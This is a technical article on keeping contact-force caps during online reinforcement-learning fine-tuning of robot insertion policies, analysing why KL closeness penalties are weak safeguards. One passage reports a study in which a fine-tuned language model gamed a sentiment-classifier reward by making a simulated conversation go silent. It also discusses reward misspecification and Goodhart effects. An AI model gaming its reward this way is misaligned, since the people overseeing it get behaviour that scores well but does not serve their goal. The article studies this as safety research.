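# Hard Safety Limits During Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning

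## What is a hard force limit, and why does online fine-tuning put it at risk?

A robot policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into its next action. Engineers often train a policy in two stages, starting with demonstrations, which are recordings of people steering the robot through the task. In the second stage, called online fine-tuning, the policy practises on the real robot and learns from the data it gathers. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when good outcomes follow them. Some of the actions the policy tries during this practice will be bad, and they can break things.

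A hard limit is a bound that must hold at every time step, including during training. Standard reinforcement learning has no such bound. Many fine-tuning methods penalise the new policy for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. Since that behaviour was mostly safe, the penalty might also serve as a safety measure, and a concrete case makes this easier to judge.

Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to push an electrical connector into its socket, and it usually succeeds, though slowly. Too much force cracks the housing or bends the pins, so the arm must never press harder than a set number of newtons, called the force cap, $F_{\max}$. Any time step at which the force exceeds the cap is a violation. One example of a cap is 5 N, the contact limit in the collision tests of *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for connector insertion on a real robot. The equipment for this task is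 ordinary. *ContactDP* (2026) uses one learned policy to plug in two multi-pin connectors and a USB connector with a Mitsubishi industrial arm that has a force sensor between its flange and gripper.

*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), from the company Physical Intelligence, is the closest published match to the whole case. It describes using reinforcement learning to improve a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, on tasks that included plugging in an Ethernet cable. Each task took between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. At 50 control steps per second, that is between 45,000 and 900,000 time steps, and a hard limit has to hold on every one.

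Some notation helps from here on. At step $t$ the policy $\pi$ observes a state $s_t$ (images, joint positions, sensor readings) and draws an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution $\pi(a\mid s_t)$. A reward $r_t$ scores the result. One attempt at the task is an episode, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

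where the discount $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The pretrained policy from which fine-tuning starts is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

### Four readings of "never more than 5 N"

An engineer who wants to build the cap into a learning algorithm has to pick a formula for it, and the usual candidates differ a great deal in strength. Write $F_t$ for the contact force at step $t$. The literal reading is the hard limit:

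$$F_t\le F_{\max}\quad\text{for every } t \text{ in every episode.}$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) puts robot torque limits in this class. It adds that such constraints are hard to handle through learning, so engineers often enforce them with a mechanism outside the policy.

A weaker requirement allows a small chance $\delta$ that an episode contains a violation:

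$$\Pr\big(F_t\le F_{\max}\ \text{for all } t=0,\dots,T\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this whole-episode form. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review that spans control theory and reinforcement learning, applies the probability to each time step separately. The two forms are easy to confuse but differ greatly in practice. If every step is safe with probability 0.999 and violations occur independently, an insertion of 500 steps (ten seconds at 50 Hz) has only about a 61 per cent chance of finishing without a violation.

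Weaker again is a budget on the average. Count the violating steps in an episode and require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{F_t>F_{\max}\}\Big]\le d,$$

which is the form that a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) uses. With $d=1$, a policy satisfies the budget if it performs 99 clean insertions and then spends two full seconds above the cap in the hundredth. The count also treats a step at 6 N and a step at 60 N alike, though a designer can swap in a cost that grows with the excess. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, draws the general conclusion that an expected budget guarantees nothing about an individual trajectory and that step-by-step protection at run time has to supply the rest.

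Last comes mere discouragement. The designer subtracts a charge for excess force from the reward and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(0,\,F_t-F_{\max})\Big].$$

This expression contains no bound. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily violations are penalized, and the policy will still commit them where the reward gained exceeds the penalty. Brunke and colleagues place both the average budget and the penalty on the lowest of their three levels of safety, where a method only encourages the robot to respect a constraint. For a force cap, it is useful to distinguish the two, because a budget at least includes a number that someone can check.

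A measured success rate belongs to none of the four. In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) trained a policy that takes the force limit as an input and chooses the insertion speed and a controller gain to suit it. In simulation, 85.8 per cent of insertions succeeded without exceeding the limit, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points over five training runs. He and Deng guarantee the range of the gain, but they only test the force limit.

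The force cap for a connector should be a hard constraint because the robot can't undo a cracked socket, even though the damage is small. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases in which one violation is catastrophic, and accepts soft ones in simulation, for preferences, and where the system can recover from an overshoot. It also notes that hard constraints require an accurate model and some excess caution. Soft methods need no explicit model of the robot or its surroundings, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), because the agent learns about safety from experience, but with a force cap it would gain that experience by exceeding the cap.

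A hard limit applies during training as well as afterwards. A training run that destroyed three connectors broke the limit, even if the finished policy is gentle. Brunke and colleagues want guarantees for both periods, partly to avoid costly hardware failures during learning. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) organise their survey, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, around the same division between exploration and execution.

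A policy can't damage real hardware while it trains in simulation. *InsertAnything* (2026) reports a policy that learned a single insertion task in simulation and then succeeded in 95 per cent of trials across eight unfamiliar tasks on a real robot. Online fine-tuning lets a policy practise on the actual part, but its mistakes during training can then cause real damage.

Some guarantees cover the training period, but they can still allow violations. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the starting policy meets its constraint, with high probability the policy stays within a margin of that constraint after every update. The margin depends on the bias of the algorithm's estimates and on the number of trial runs per update. Even if the margin were zero, the whole-episode constraint with $\delta=0.01$ would allow an average of ten episodes with violations over 1,000 training episodes, the upper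 end of what Xu and colleagues ran.

### Where contact force comes from

The policy in the connector case chooses positions rather than forces. Pham and Pham (2019) explain in *Convex Controller Synthesis for Robot Contact* that most industrial robots are built this way. The user sends a target position, and an internal controller that the user generally can't alter drives the arm there as exactly as possible. If the target lies behind a surface, the arm keeps pushing towards it.

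The simplest model treats the surface as a spring. *A General Scheme Implicit Force Control for a Flexible-Link Manipulator* (2017) writes it as

$$F=K_e\,(x-x_0),$$

where $x_0$ is the point of first contact, $x$ the position of the tool tip and $K_e$ the stiffness of the surface. A very stiff arm reaches its target almost regardless of resistance, so $x-x_0$ is close to the depth that the policy commanded. Pham and Pham give stiffnesses for the surfaces in their experiments, and the other two columns follow by arithmetic.

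| Surface | Stiffness (N/mm) | Force at 1 mm depth | Depth at which force reaches 5 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam | 3 | 3 N | 1.67 mm |
| Hard paper | 20 | 20 N | 0.25 mm |
| Aluminium | 60 | 60 N | 0.083 mm |
| Steel | 80 | 80 N | 0.063 mm |

The same command is harmless on foam but exceeds the force cap sixteenfold on steel. Zhang and colleagues conclude that position alone is not enough to reason about safety once there is contact. If the arm is also compliant, with stiffness $K_a$, the arm and surface act as two springs in series, and the force at commanded depth $d$ is $\frac{K_aK_e}{K_a+K_e}\,d$. This force never exceeds $K_a d$, however hard the surface, which is why the choice of motor controller matters so much.

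The spring model also leaves things out, chiefly impact and delay. Pham and Pham measured a delay of 36 milliseconds between a command and the response of their robot's joints. An arm approaching at 5 mm/s covers 0.18 mm in that time, which on steel produces about 14 N before any correction. In their sliding test, which aimed for a steady 5 N, even the best controller produced sharp overshoots on touching the stiff materials. In the *SHaRe-RL* collision test, the experimenters commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, and the measured force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N limit after 0.3 seconds on average. That is a good result for an industrial controller, but it does not satisfy a hard limit, because any force above 5 N is a violation, even during the first 0.3 seconds.

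### Why fine-tune at all, and what goes wrong

Imitation struggles with this sort of task. Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026), in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*, call it data-inefficient and brittle when irrelevant details of the scene change. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) describes how small errors accumulate during contact until the policy is in a situation that no demonstration covered, from which it has not learned to recover. Skilled demonstrators rarely get stuck, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery.

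The gains from practice can be large. Xu and colleagues raised success on a difficult screw-driving task from 20 to 65 per cent. On the Ethernet task, where the pretrained policy was already reliable, fine-tuning made the critical phase about three times faster, and half of the fine-tuned insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The fine-tuned policy goes straight into the port instead of approaching, backing off, adjusting and trying again as the pretrained one did.

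Each thing that produces this improvement also threatens the cap. The first is exploration, the practice of trying actions other than the apparent best in order to find better ones. The usual method adds Gaussian noise to the action, and Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by researchers in the field, warns that such noise can break constraints that must hold at every moment. In the spring model, if the connector is just touching a steel surface, the arm tracks its commands exactly, and the noise in depth has a standard deviation of 0.05 mm, then roughly one draw in ten produces a force above 5 N. Smaller noise makes this rarer, but a Gaussian has no largest value, so the probability never reaches zero.

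The reward can add to the risk. In the work of Xu and colleagues, a human supervisor marks each episode as a success or a failure, and the policy receives a reward of 1 or 0, so a successful insertion at 30 N is rewarded as much as one at 3 N. Discounting also favors speed. With $\gamma=0.999$ per step, a value chosen for illustration, success after 250 steps is worth 0.78, while success after 750 steps is worth 0.47. Moving faster increases the contact force. Tripling the approach speed in the delay calculation above raises the force on steel from 14 N to 43 N.

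Practice also leads to states and behaviours that the demonstrations never contained. When the fine-tuned Ethernet policy misses at the first attempt, it presses and wiggles the connector until it slides in. Xu and colleagues found no such behaviour in the demonstrations and reasonably present it as evidence that the robot can go beyond imitation. But the demonstrations therefore provide no record of how much force is safe when pushing on the plastic housing in this way. The policy also executes ten actions, lasting a fifth of a second, between observations, and contact can begin and build up within that interval. A human operator could take over during training, but would react too slowly to catch a force spike that lasts a few time steps.

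### The closeness penalty

The common way to restrain all this is to charge the policy for departing from the reference policy. The standard measure of departure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which for a given state is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. Its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. *VLAW* (2026) gives the resulting objective for a robot policy:

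$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of an episode, and $\beta$ is the extra reward needed to justify each nat of departure.

The order of the two policies matters. Suppose the reference policy pushes gently 99 per cent of the time and hard 1 per cent of the time, and the new policy does each half the time. The divergence is 1.61 nats with the new policy first, as in the formula, and 0.64 with the reference first. The formula's order heavily penalises doing what the reference policy rarely does, while the reverse mainly penalises dropping what it often does. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, use the reverse order on a simulated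 robot. They phase out the penalty by holding $\beta$ constant for 100,000 training steps, then reducing it to zero over the next 200,000 and keeping it there. They wanted faster learning, and their method matched ordinary training with about half the practice. Xu and colleagues penalise the squared distance between the new action and the pretrained one, which plays a similar role. Removing this term reduced performance more than any other change they tried.

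The penalty is therefore useful as an aid to learning, but it is a weak safeguard. It does not even discourage force as such, because the objective contains no term for force. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) derives the objective's optimal solution for the single-choice case, which is to multiply the reference probability of each option by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale. In the earlier example, the hard push has a probability of 1 per cent under the reference policy. If it receives $5\beta$ more reward than the gentle one, its probability rises to 60 per cent under the new policy.

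A nat of divergence also doesn't correspond to a fixed number of newtons. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is 1 mm, shifting the mean 1 mm deeper into the surface produces a divergence of half a nat. That shift adds 3 N on foam and 80 N on steel, but the divergence is the same because it depends only on the distributions over commands, not on the stiffness of the surface.

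## How much protection does staying close to the pretrained policy give?

A closeness penalty has no term for force, but it could still protect the connector indirectly. If the reference policy presses gently and the new policy behaves much like it, the new policy should press gently too. This argument holds under certain conditions, and an engineer can compare the numbers it gives with a force cap.

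### What closeness implies when the reference policy is safe

If the reference policy never exceeds the cap, and the robot responds to commands exactly as before, then any new policy at a finite KL divergence from the reference never exceeds the cap either. Each action contributes $\pi\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ to the divergence, which is infinite if the new policy gives some probability to an action that the reference never takes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) spell out this convention in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prefer KL to other measures of distance for safety because what is impossible under the base policy stays impossible. The protection would also cover training, as long as every policy that runs on the robot has a finite KL divergence from the reference.

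This protection depends on putting the new policy first in the divergence formula. If the reference comes first, the divergence can stay finite even when the new policy takes actions that the reference never takes, so the reversed penalty that Poyarkov and colleagues use doesn't give this protection. The squared distance that Xu and colleagues use doesn't either, because it is finite for any pair of actions.

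A reference policy that violates the cap rarely still gives a bound. Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains a violation under the reference policy, and $q$ the same probability under the new one. Write $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $P$ for the two distributions over complete episodes. Now reduce each episode to one fact, whether it contained a violation. The data-processing inequality states that two distributions can't move further apart in KL when the same function is applied to both. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning in language models, applies it to right and wrong answers, and the same step works for violations:

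$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The left side is the binary KL of $q$ from $p$. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, shows that the full divergence equals this binary KL, plus $q$ times the divergence among episodes with a violation, plus $1-q$ times the divergence among those without one. The last two terms can't be negative, so dropping them gives the bound. They are zero when the new policy changes only how often violations happen, and in that case $q$ reaches the limit exactly.

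Take $p=0.01$ per cent, which is one bad insertion in 10,000. Solving for the largest $q$ gives the following.

| KL over the whole episode | KL per step, 200 steps | Highest violation probability | Expected bad episodes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 nat | 0.00005 nat | 0.4% | 4 |
| 0.1 nat | 0.0005 nat | 2.3% | 23 |
| 1 nat | 0.005 nat | 15.5% | 155 |

At 9.2 nats, which is $\ln(1/p)$, the bound allows a violation in every episode. Pinsker's inequality, $|q-p|\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, is a common shortcut but far looser here, allowing a violation rate of about 7 per cent at 0.01 nat and 71 per cent at 1 nat.

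These are upper bounds, and a real policy may stay well below them. It might diverge by a full nat because it lines up the plug better, and violate less often than the reference. But the divergence doesn't show whether a change made the behaviour safer or more dangerous, so a guarantee based on it must allow for the worst case. To guarantee that the violation rate no more than doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, the whole-episode divergence must stay below about 0.00004 nat. If that is divided evenly over 200 steps, and the actions are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, the mean command can move by only 0.06 per cent of a standard deviation at each step, which lets the policy learn almost nothing.

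The table uses the divergence of whole episodes, while engineers usually monitor the divergence per step. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), an analysis of fine-tuned language models, proves that the divergence of a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of its steps, averaged over histories that the new policy produces. The same holds for a robot whose dynamics are unchanged, because the transition probabilities of the environment appear in both $P$ and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and cancel. Four seconds of motion at 50 Hz is 200 steps, so a divergence of 0.005 nat per step adds up to 1 nat. For a Gaussian policy, 0.005 nat corresponds to shifting the mean by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in a single command. A ten-second insertion at the same rate accumulates 2.5 nats, which raises the ceiling to 34 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also advise practitioners to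 think in terms of total divergence rather than divergence per step.

### A penalty leaves the divergence open

So far we have assumed that the divergence is known. With a closeness penalty, however, the engineer chooses only the weight $\beta$, and the divergence results from training.

As the previous section described, the optimal policy for a single choice multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. No policy can do better because, as Zhang (2026) shows in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, the penalised objective of any policy equals a constant minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from this optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

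An insertion takes many steps, and an action matters partly through what it makes possible later. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the form for such problems:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return, minus later penalties, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $V^*(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When the dynamics are deterministic, the simpler rule also works for entire episodes, with each episode's reference probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward divided by $\beta$. It fails for entire episodes when the dynamics are random, because it would make lucky state transitions more likely, and a policy controls only its own actions.

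Consider a state in which the robot can press hard or gently, and let $\Delta$ be the advantage of pressing hard, the difference between the two $Q^*$ values. If the reference policy presses hard with probability $p$, the optimal policy does so with probability $q$, where

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Suppose a part fits into a tight socket only with a hard push, which cracks the housing, and success earns a reward of 1. Then $\Delta=1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a hard push grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so its probability rises from 0.01 per cent under the reference policy to 69 per cent. The divergence at this optimum is 5.7 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.57 in reward. This is less than the 0.69 that the policy gains, so the housing can crack even when the penalty works as designed.

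The outcome is also very sensitive to $\beta$. Doubling it to 0.2 reduces the probability of the hard push to 1.5 per cent, while halving it to 0.05 makes the hard push practically certain. To choose a safe $\beta$, an engineer therefore needs to know how much reward the robot could gain by breaking the cap before the robot has tried it. Cohen and colleagues had the same problem when they fine-tuned a language model with a constant penalty. A sufficiently rewarding strategy outweighed the penalty, and when they made the penalty large enough to stop that strategy, the model never started to improve. They stopped tuning the constant and limited the total divergence instead. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models training on noisy rewards as a differential equation, finds the same pattern during training. When the reward favours bad behaviour, any positive $\beta$ keeps the probability of that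 behaviour below one, but the probability can settle arbitrarily close to one if $\beta$ is small enough.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that users want to keep risk below a stated level, but the algorithm takes a penalty weight or a limit on divergence as its input, so users have to find the setting that gives the risk level they want by trial and error. If the requirement is a cap on force, the errors made during that search are violations of the cap.

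Adding a penalty for excess force to the reward does help. A penalty of $c$ for a hard push lowers its advantage to $1-c$. With $\beta=0.1$, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the probability of a hard push from 69 to 1.5 per cent, a penalty of 1 returns it to the reference level of 0.01 per cent, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to about five in a billion. The probability never reaches zero, because the exponential of a finite number is positive. Still, that is low enough for most factories, and a designer who could count on training to reach that optimum might reasonably rely on the penalty alone.

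However, that number describes a fully trained policy. According to an identity in Liu's paper, a policy's shortfall from the best penalised return equals $\beta$ times its whole-episode divergence from the optimal policy, ignoring discounting. With $\beta=0.1$, a policy that is only 0.01 short can therefore be 0.1 nat away. With the five-in-a-billion optimum as the reference, the binary bound then allows the policy to violate the cap in 0.75 per cent of episodes. A shortfall of 0.01 corresponds to one percentage point of success, roughly the statistical error in a success rate measured over 1,000 insertions. Near the end of training, a policy with several bad episodes per thousand could therefore look much the same on the return curve as one with practically none. At the beginning, the penalty for hard pushes has had no effect at all, because the robot hasn't yet learned how heavily they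 are penalised.

### How safe is the reference policy?

All these figures start from $p$, and in practice nobody knows $p$ to within a factor of ten.

A policy with Gaussian actions almost never gives zero probability to a command that would break the cap, because a Gaussian gives some probability to every command. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that the KL divergence between two Gaussians is always finite. KL's main advantage, an infinite penalty for doing what the reference policy never does, therefore never applies. As the previous section showed, noise alone can break the cap when the connector is just touching steel. Even with a standard deviation of only 0.02 mm, about one step in 1,100 exceeds 5 N, and the chance of at least one violation over 200 independent steps is 16 per cent.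 An engineer can cut off the Gaussian's tails by restricting the range of commands, but that restriction would provide the same protection without a KL penalty.

Clean demonstrations don't establish a small $p$ either. If $n$ independent episodes pass without a violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about $3/n$. Supporting the figure of 0.01 per cent would therefore take about 30,000 clean insertions. A hundred clean insertions are consistent with a rate of 3 per cent, and a divergence of 0.1 nat could raise that to 13 per cent. The reference policy would also have to perform these insertions on the robot, whereas a person performs the demonstrations.

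The dynamics can change even if the policy stays the same. Since the divergence takes no account of stiffness, an unchanged policy can break the cap on a harder part at a divergence of zero. When the material changes, the response probabilities no longer cancel, and the inequality would need an extra term for the change in dynamics, which no penalty on the policy measures. Prinster and colleagues state that in their method the change of policy is the only difference between past and future data if the environment is stationary. On a production line, a new batch of sockets or a worn fixture is enough to break that assumption.

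### The demonstrator and the imitation

The reference policy in fine-tuning is a network trained to imitate a person. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can stay close to this network without staying close to the person. So even if the person has never crushed a connector and would be an excellent reference policy, staying close to the network may not prevent the fine-tuned policy from crushing one.

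Their simplest result is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two small divergences do not guarantee that the third is small. Suppose the person never presses hard, but the imitation does in 0.5 per cent of attempts. The divergence of the person from the imitation, which imitation training tries to minimise, is only 0.005 nat. If the fine-tuned policy copies the imitation exactly, its divergence from the imitation is zero. But its divergence from the person, which is the one that matters, is infinite, because the policy sometimes presses hard and the person never does.

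Novel situations make this worse. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrations and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that predicts the person well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, then predicts whatever behaviour earns nearly maximal reward. Until the event happens, both programs fit the demonstrations equally well, so the imitator must give the longer one some weight. A reinforcement learner can wait for the event and then adopt the rewarding behaviour. Their Theorem 1 bounds the divergence this requires by the length of the extra code, which describes the event, the reward and the target level of return. The bound is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe. Neither the length of the episode nor the number of demonstrations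 appears in it.

More demonstrations help only very slightly. They use up the simple events, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For the connector, a new event might be a plug that has slipped sideways in the gripper. No recording shows what the person would do then, so the imitation can't rule out that the person would push harder.

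They looked for the effect in a real system by fine-tuning Mixtral, a large language model, to play a teacher in a text conversation. An unmodified copy of the model wrote the student's lines, and a sentiment classifier scored them to provide the reward. They limited the total divergence over each 256-token episode to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start of the episode, while the teacher established the silence. After that, the unmodified model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but couldn't fully sustain it. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat version in 85 per cent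 of comparisons and to the 20-nat version in 89 per cent.

Fine-tuning can make an outcome with a probability of one in 22,000 certain while keeping the KL divergence from the pretrained policy to 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the pretrained model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned from.

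It is uncertain how much of this applies to a robot arm. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment confirms parts of the argument rather than the theorem. Mixtral also conditions on everything written so far, which is why an initial silence made later silence likely, whereas many robot policies receive only the current images and joint positions. But the physical state can have a similar effect. Once a few hard pushes have wedged the plug at an angle, even the reference policy may well keep pushing, and further damage then adds nothing to the divergence.

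Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy rather than the penalty. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives a hard push 2 per cent and a gentle one 98 per cent, while another gives them 0 and 100 per cent. The imitator then gives the hard push 0 and the gentle one 98 per cent, and asks for help the remaining 2 per cent of the time. If the set contains the true model of the person, every policy within a given divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the person. The imitator also gives zero probability to anything the person never does, so the favourable case at the start of this section applies again.

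The pessimistic imitator needs a person on call, although its requests become rarer, since the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite. Fallback policies, covered in a later section, also hand over control in doubtful states. The pessimistic imitator isn't yet a practical method, because the exact version is intractable and nobody has a tested approximation. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend an ensemble of networks as a substitute where catastrophic outcomes are possible. The person's record would still have to be clean on parts of the same stiffness.

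### When the reference is too sure of itself

Networks trained on demonstrations are often too confident in unfamiliar states, where an ideal imitator would be uncertain. Rudner and colleagues trained Gaussian policies on expert recordings, including some of a simulated robot hand opening a door. The policies' predicted variance was small along the recorded trajectories and fell almost to zero away from them, where the policies had no data.

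The effect on a closeness penalty follows from the formula for two Gaussians. With means $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma_0$ for the new and reference policies,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12 .$$

If the new policy moves its mean by 0.1 mm and keeps the reference policy's spread, $\sigma_0$, the divergence is 0.005 nat when that spread is 1 mm, but 50 nats when it has collapsed to 0.01 mm. The training gradient also grows as $1/\sigma_0^2$. Rudner and colleagues tested the effects with a reference policy whose mean actions reached 60 per cent of the best performance, changing only its variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning became unstable or stalled. Variances below 0.001 caused numerical overflow.

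A huge penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one, but this doesn't necessarily help with the force cap, because the network has extrapolated the old policy's action without evidence. If the plug is jammed and the network confidently predicts that the arm should keep pushing, the penalty strongly discourages backing off, even though the arm needs to be free to retreat. It penalizes a 0.1 mm deviation away from the surface exactly as much as a 0.1 mm deviation into it.

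Using a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predicted variance grows with distance from the data, solved the problem, while a variance floor, ensembles and extra regularisation did not. In the door task, Rudner and colleagues gave several reference policies the same mean actions and changed only how they computed the variance. The fine-tuned policy succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process, but with the neural-network variances its success rate never exceeded 20 per cent and later fell. This is strong evidence that the variance caused the failures. However, the Gaussian process works by relaxing the penalty in unfamiliar states. With a spread of 1 mm, moving 0.1 mm deeper adds only 0.005 nat to the penalty but 8 N to the force on steel, so the learner is free to explore where nobody has checked the forces.

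*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault. A policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations can give zero probability to actions the demonstrator sometimes takes. The paper constructs cases in which, with too few demonstrations, at least half of all possible training sets produce an imitation that excludes every nearly optimal policy. Fine-tuning that keeps the divergence from the pretrained policy finite can't restore a missing action, which might be the careful retreat. The paper's method trains the policy to reproduce the range of behaviour consistent with the demonstrations, which widens the action distribution where data are thin. This made later fine-tuning more efficient in simulation and on real robots, without making the pretrained policy worse at its task. But a wider distribution also contains more hard pushes, so an engineer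 who adopts the method should expect $p$ to rise and measure it again.

### Rare events and extreme forces

The binary bound limits how often the cap is broken, but some engineers would rather monitor the average force. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a small divergence doesn't limit the average of a quantity that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. For any chosen level and any divergence above zero, some policy raises the mean above that level while staying below that divergence.

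The construction shifts a little probability onto values beyond a distant threshold $t$. Suppose the reference exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the new policy does so with probability $10/t$. The mean rises by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the new policy exceeds the threshold once in 100,000 tries instead of once in a trillion, and the divergence is about 0.00015 nat. Increasing $t$ makes the divergence even smaller. Kwa and colleagues extend the result from single distributions to policies in tasks where the dynamics are deterministic and the return depends only on the final state.

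Taken literally, this can't happen with contact force, because an arm's maximum motor torque and joint speed limit the force of a push or an impact. A bounded quantity isn't heavy-tailed, and for light tails Kwa and colleagues prove that the mean stays bounded when the divergence is bounded, and approaches the reference mean as the divergence goes to zero. However, the force can still exceed the cap. Suppose the arm can produce at most 200 N. At 0.01 nat the binary bound allows a violation in 0.4 per cent of episodes, each possibly at full force. Those violations would raise the mean peak force by less than 1 N, so a chart of average force would hardly change even if four connectors in every thousand broke.

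The theorem applies more directly to the reward. The papers by Kwa and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues both address the concern that the reward measures what people want imperfectly. A robot reward computed by a learned model from camera images could occasionally be wrong by a large amount, and if the errors were heavy-tailed, the policy could collect enormous reward while barely diverging from the pretrained policy. This can't happen with a bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 success signal that Xu and colleagues use. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for language and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails, so the effect is possible but they did not observe it.

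Other measures of distance treat rare events differently. Total variation, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any event, restricts them less well than KL, because a limit of 0.05 allows an event to go from impossible to 5 per cent. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only the actions that maximise reward gain probability, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The chi-squared divergence is stricter than KL. For a yes-or-no outcome it is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the outcome's probability under the reference policy and $q$ its probability under the new one. Raising the probability of a violation from 0.01 per cent to 15.5 per cent gives a KL divergence of 1 nat but a chi-squared divergence of 240. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend applying chi-squared to the distribution of states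 and actions that a policy visits, rather than to its choices in each state. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation, and in language-model training, this kind of regularisation gave better results on the true objective than penalising differences in action choice. Their guarantee concerns the average true reward.

The strictest method is a cap on the likelihood ratio, which Prinster and colleagues use. If no episode is more than ten times as probable under the new policy as under the reference, the violation probability can grow at most tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent. At that upper limit, 1,000 training episodes could still contain one violation on average. A later section examines this approach of limiting distance from the reference policy rather than penalizing it.

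## What happens to safety when pretrained robot policies are fine-tuned online?

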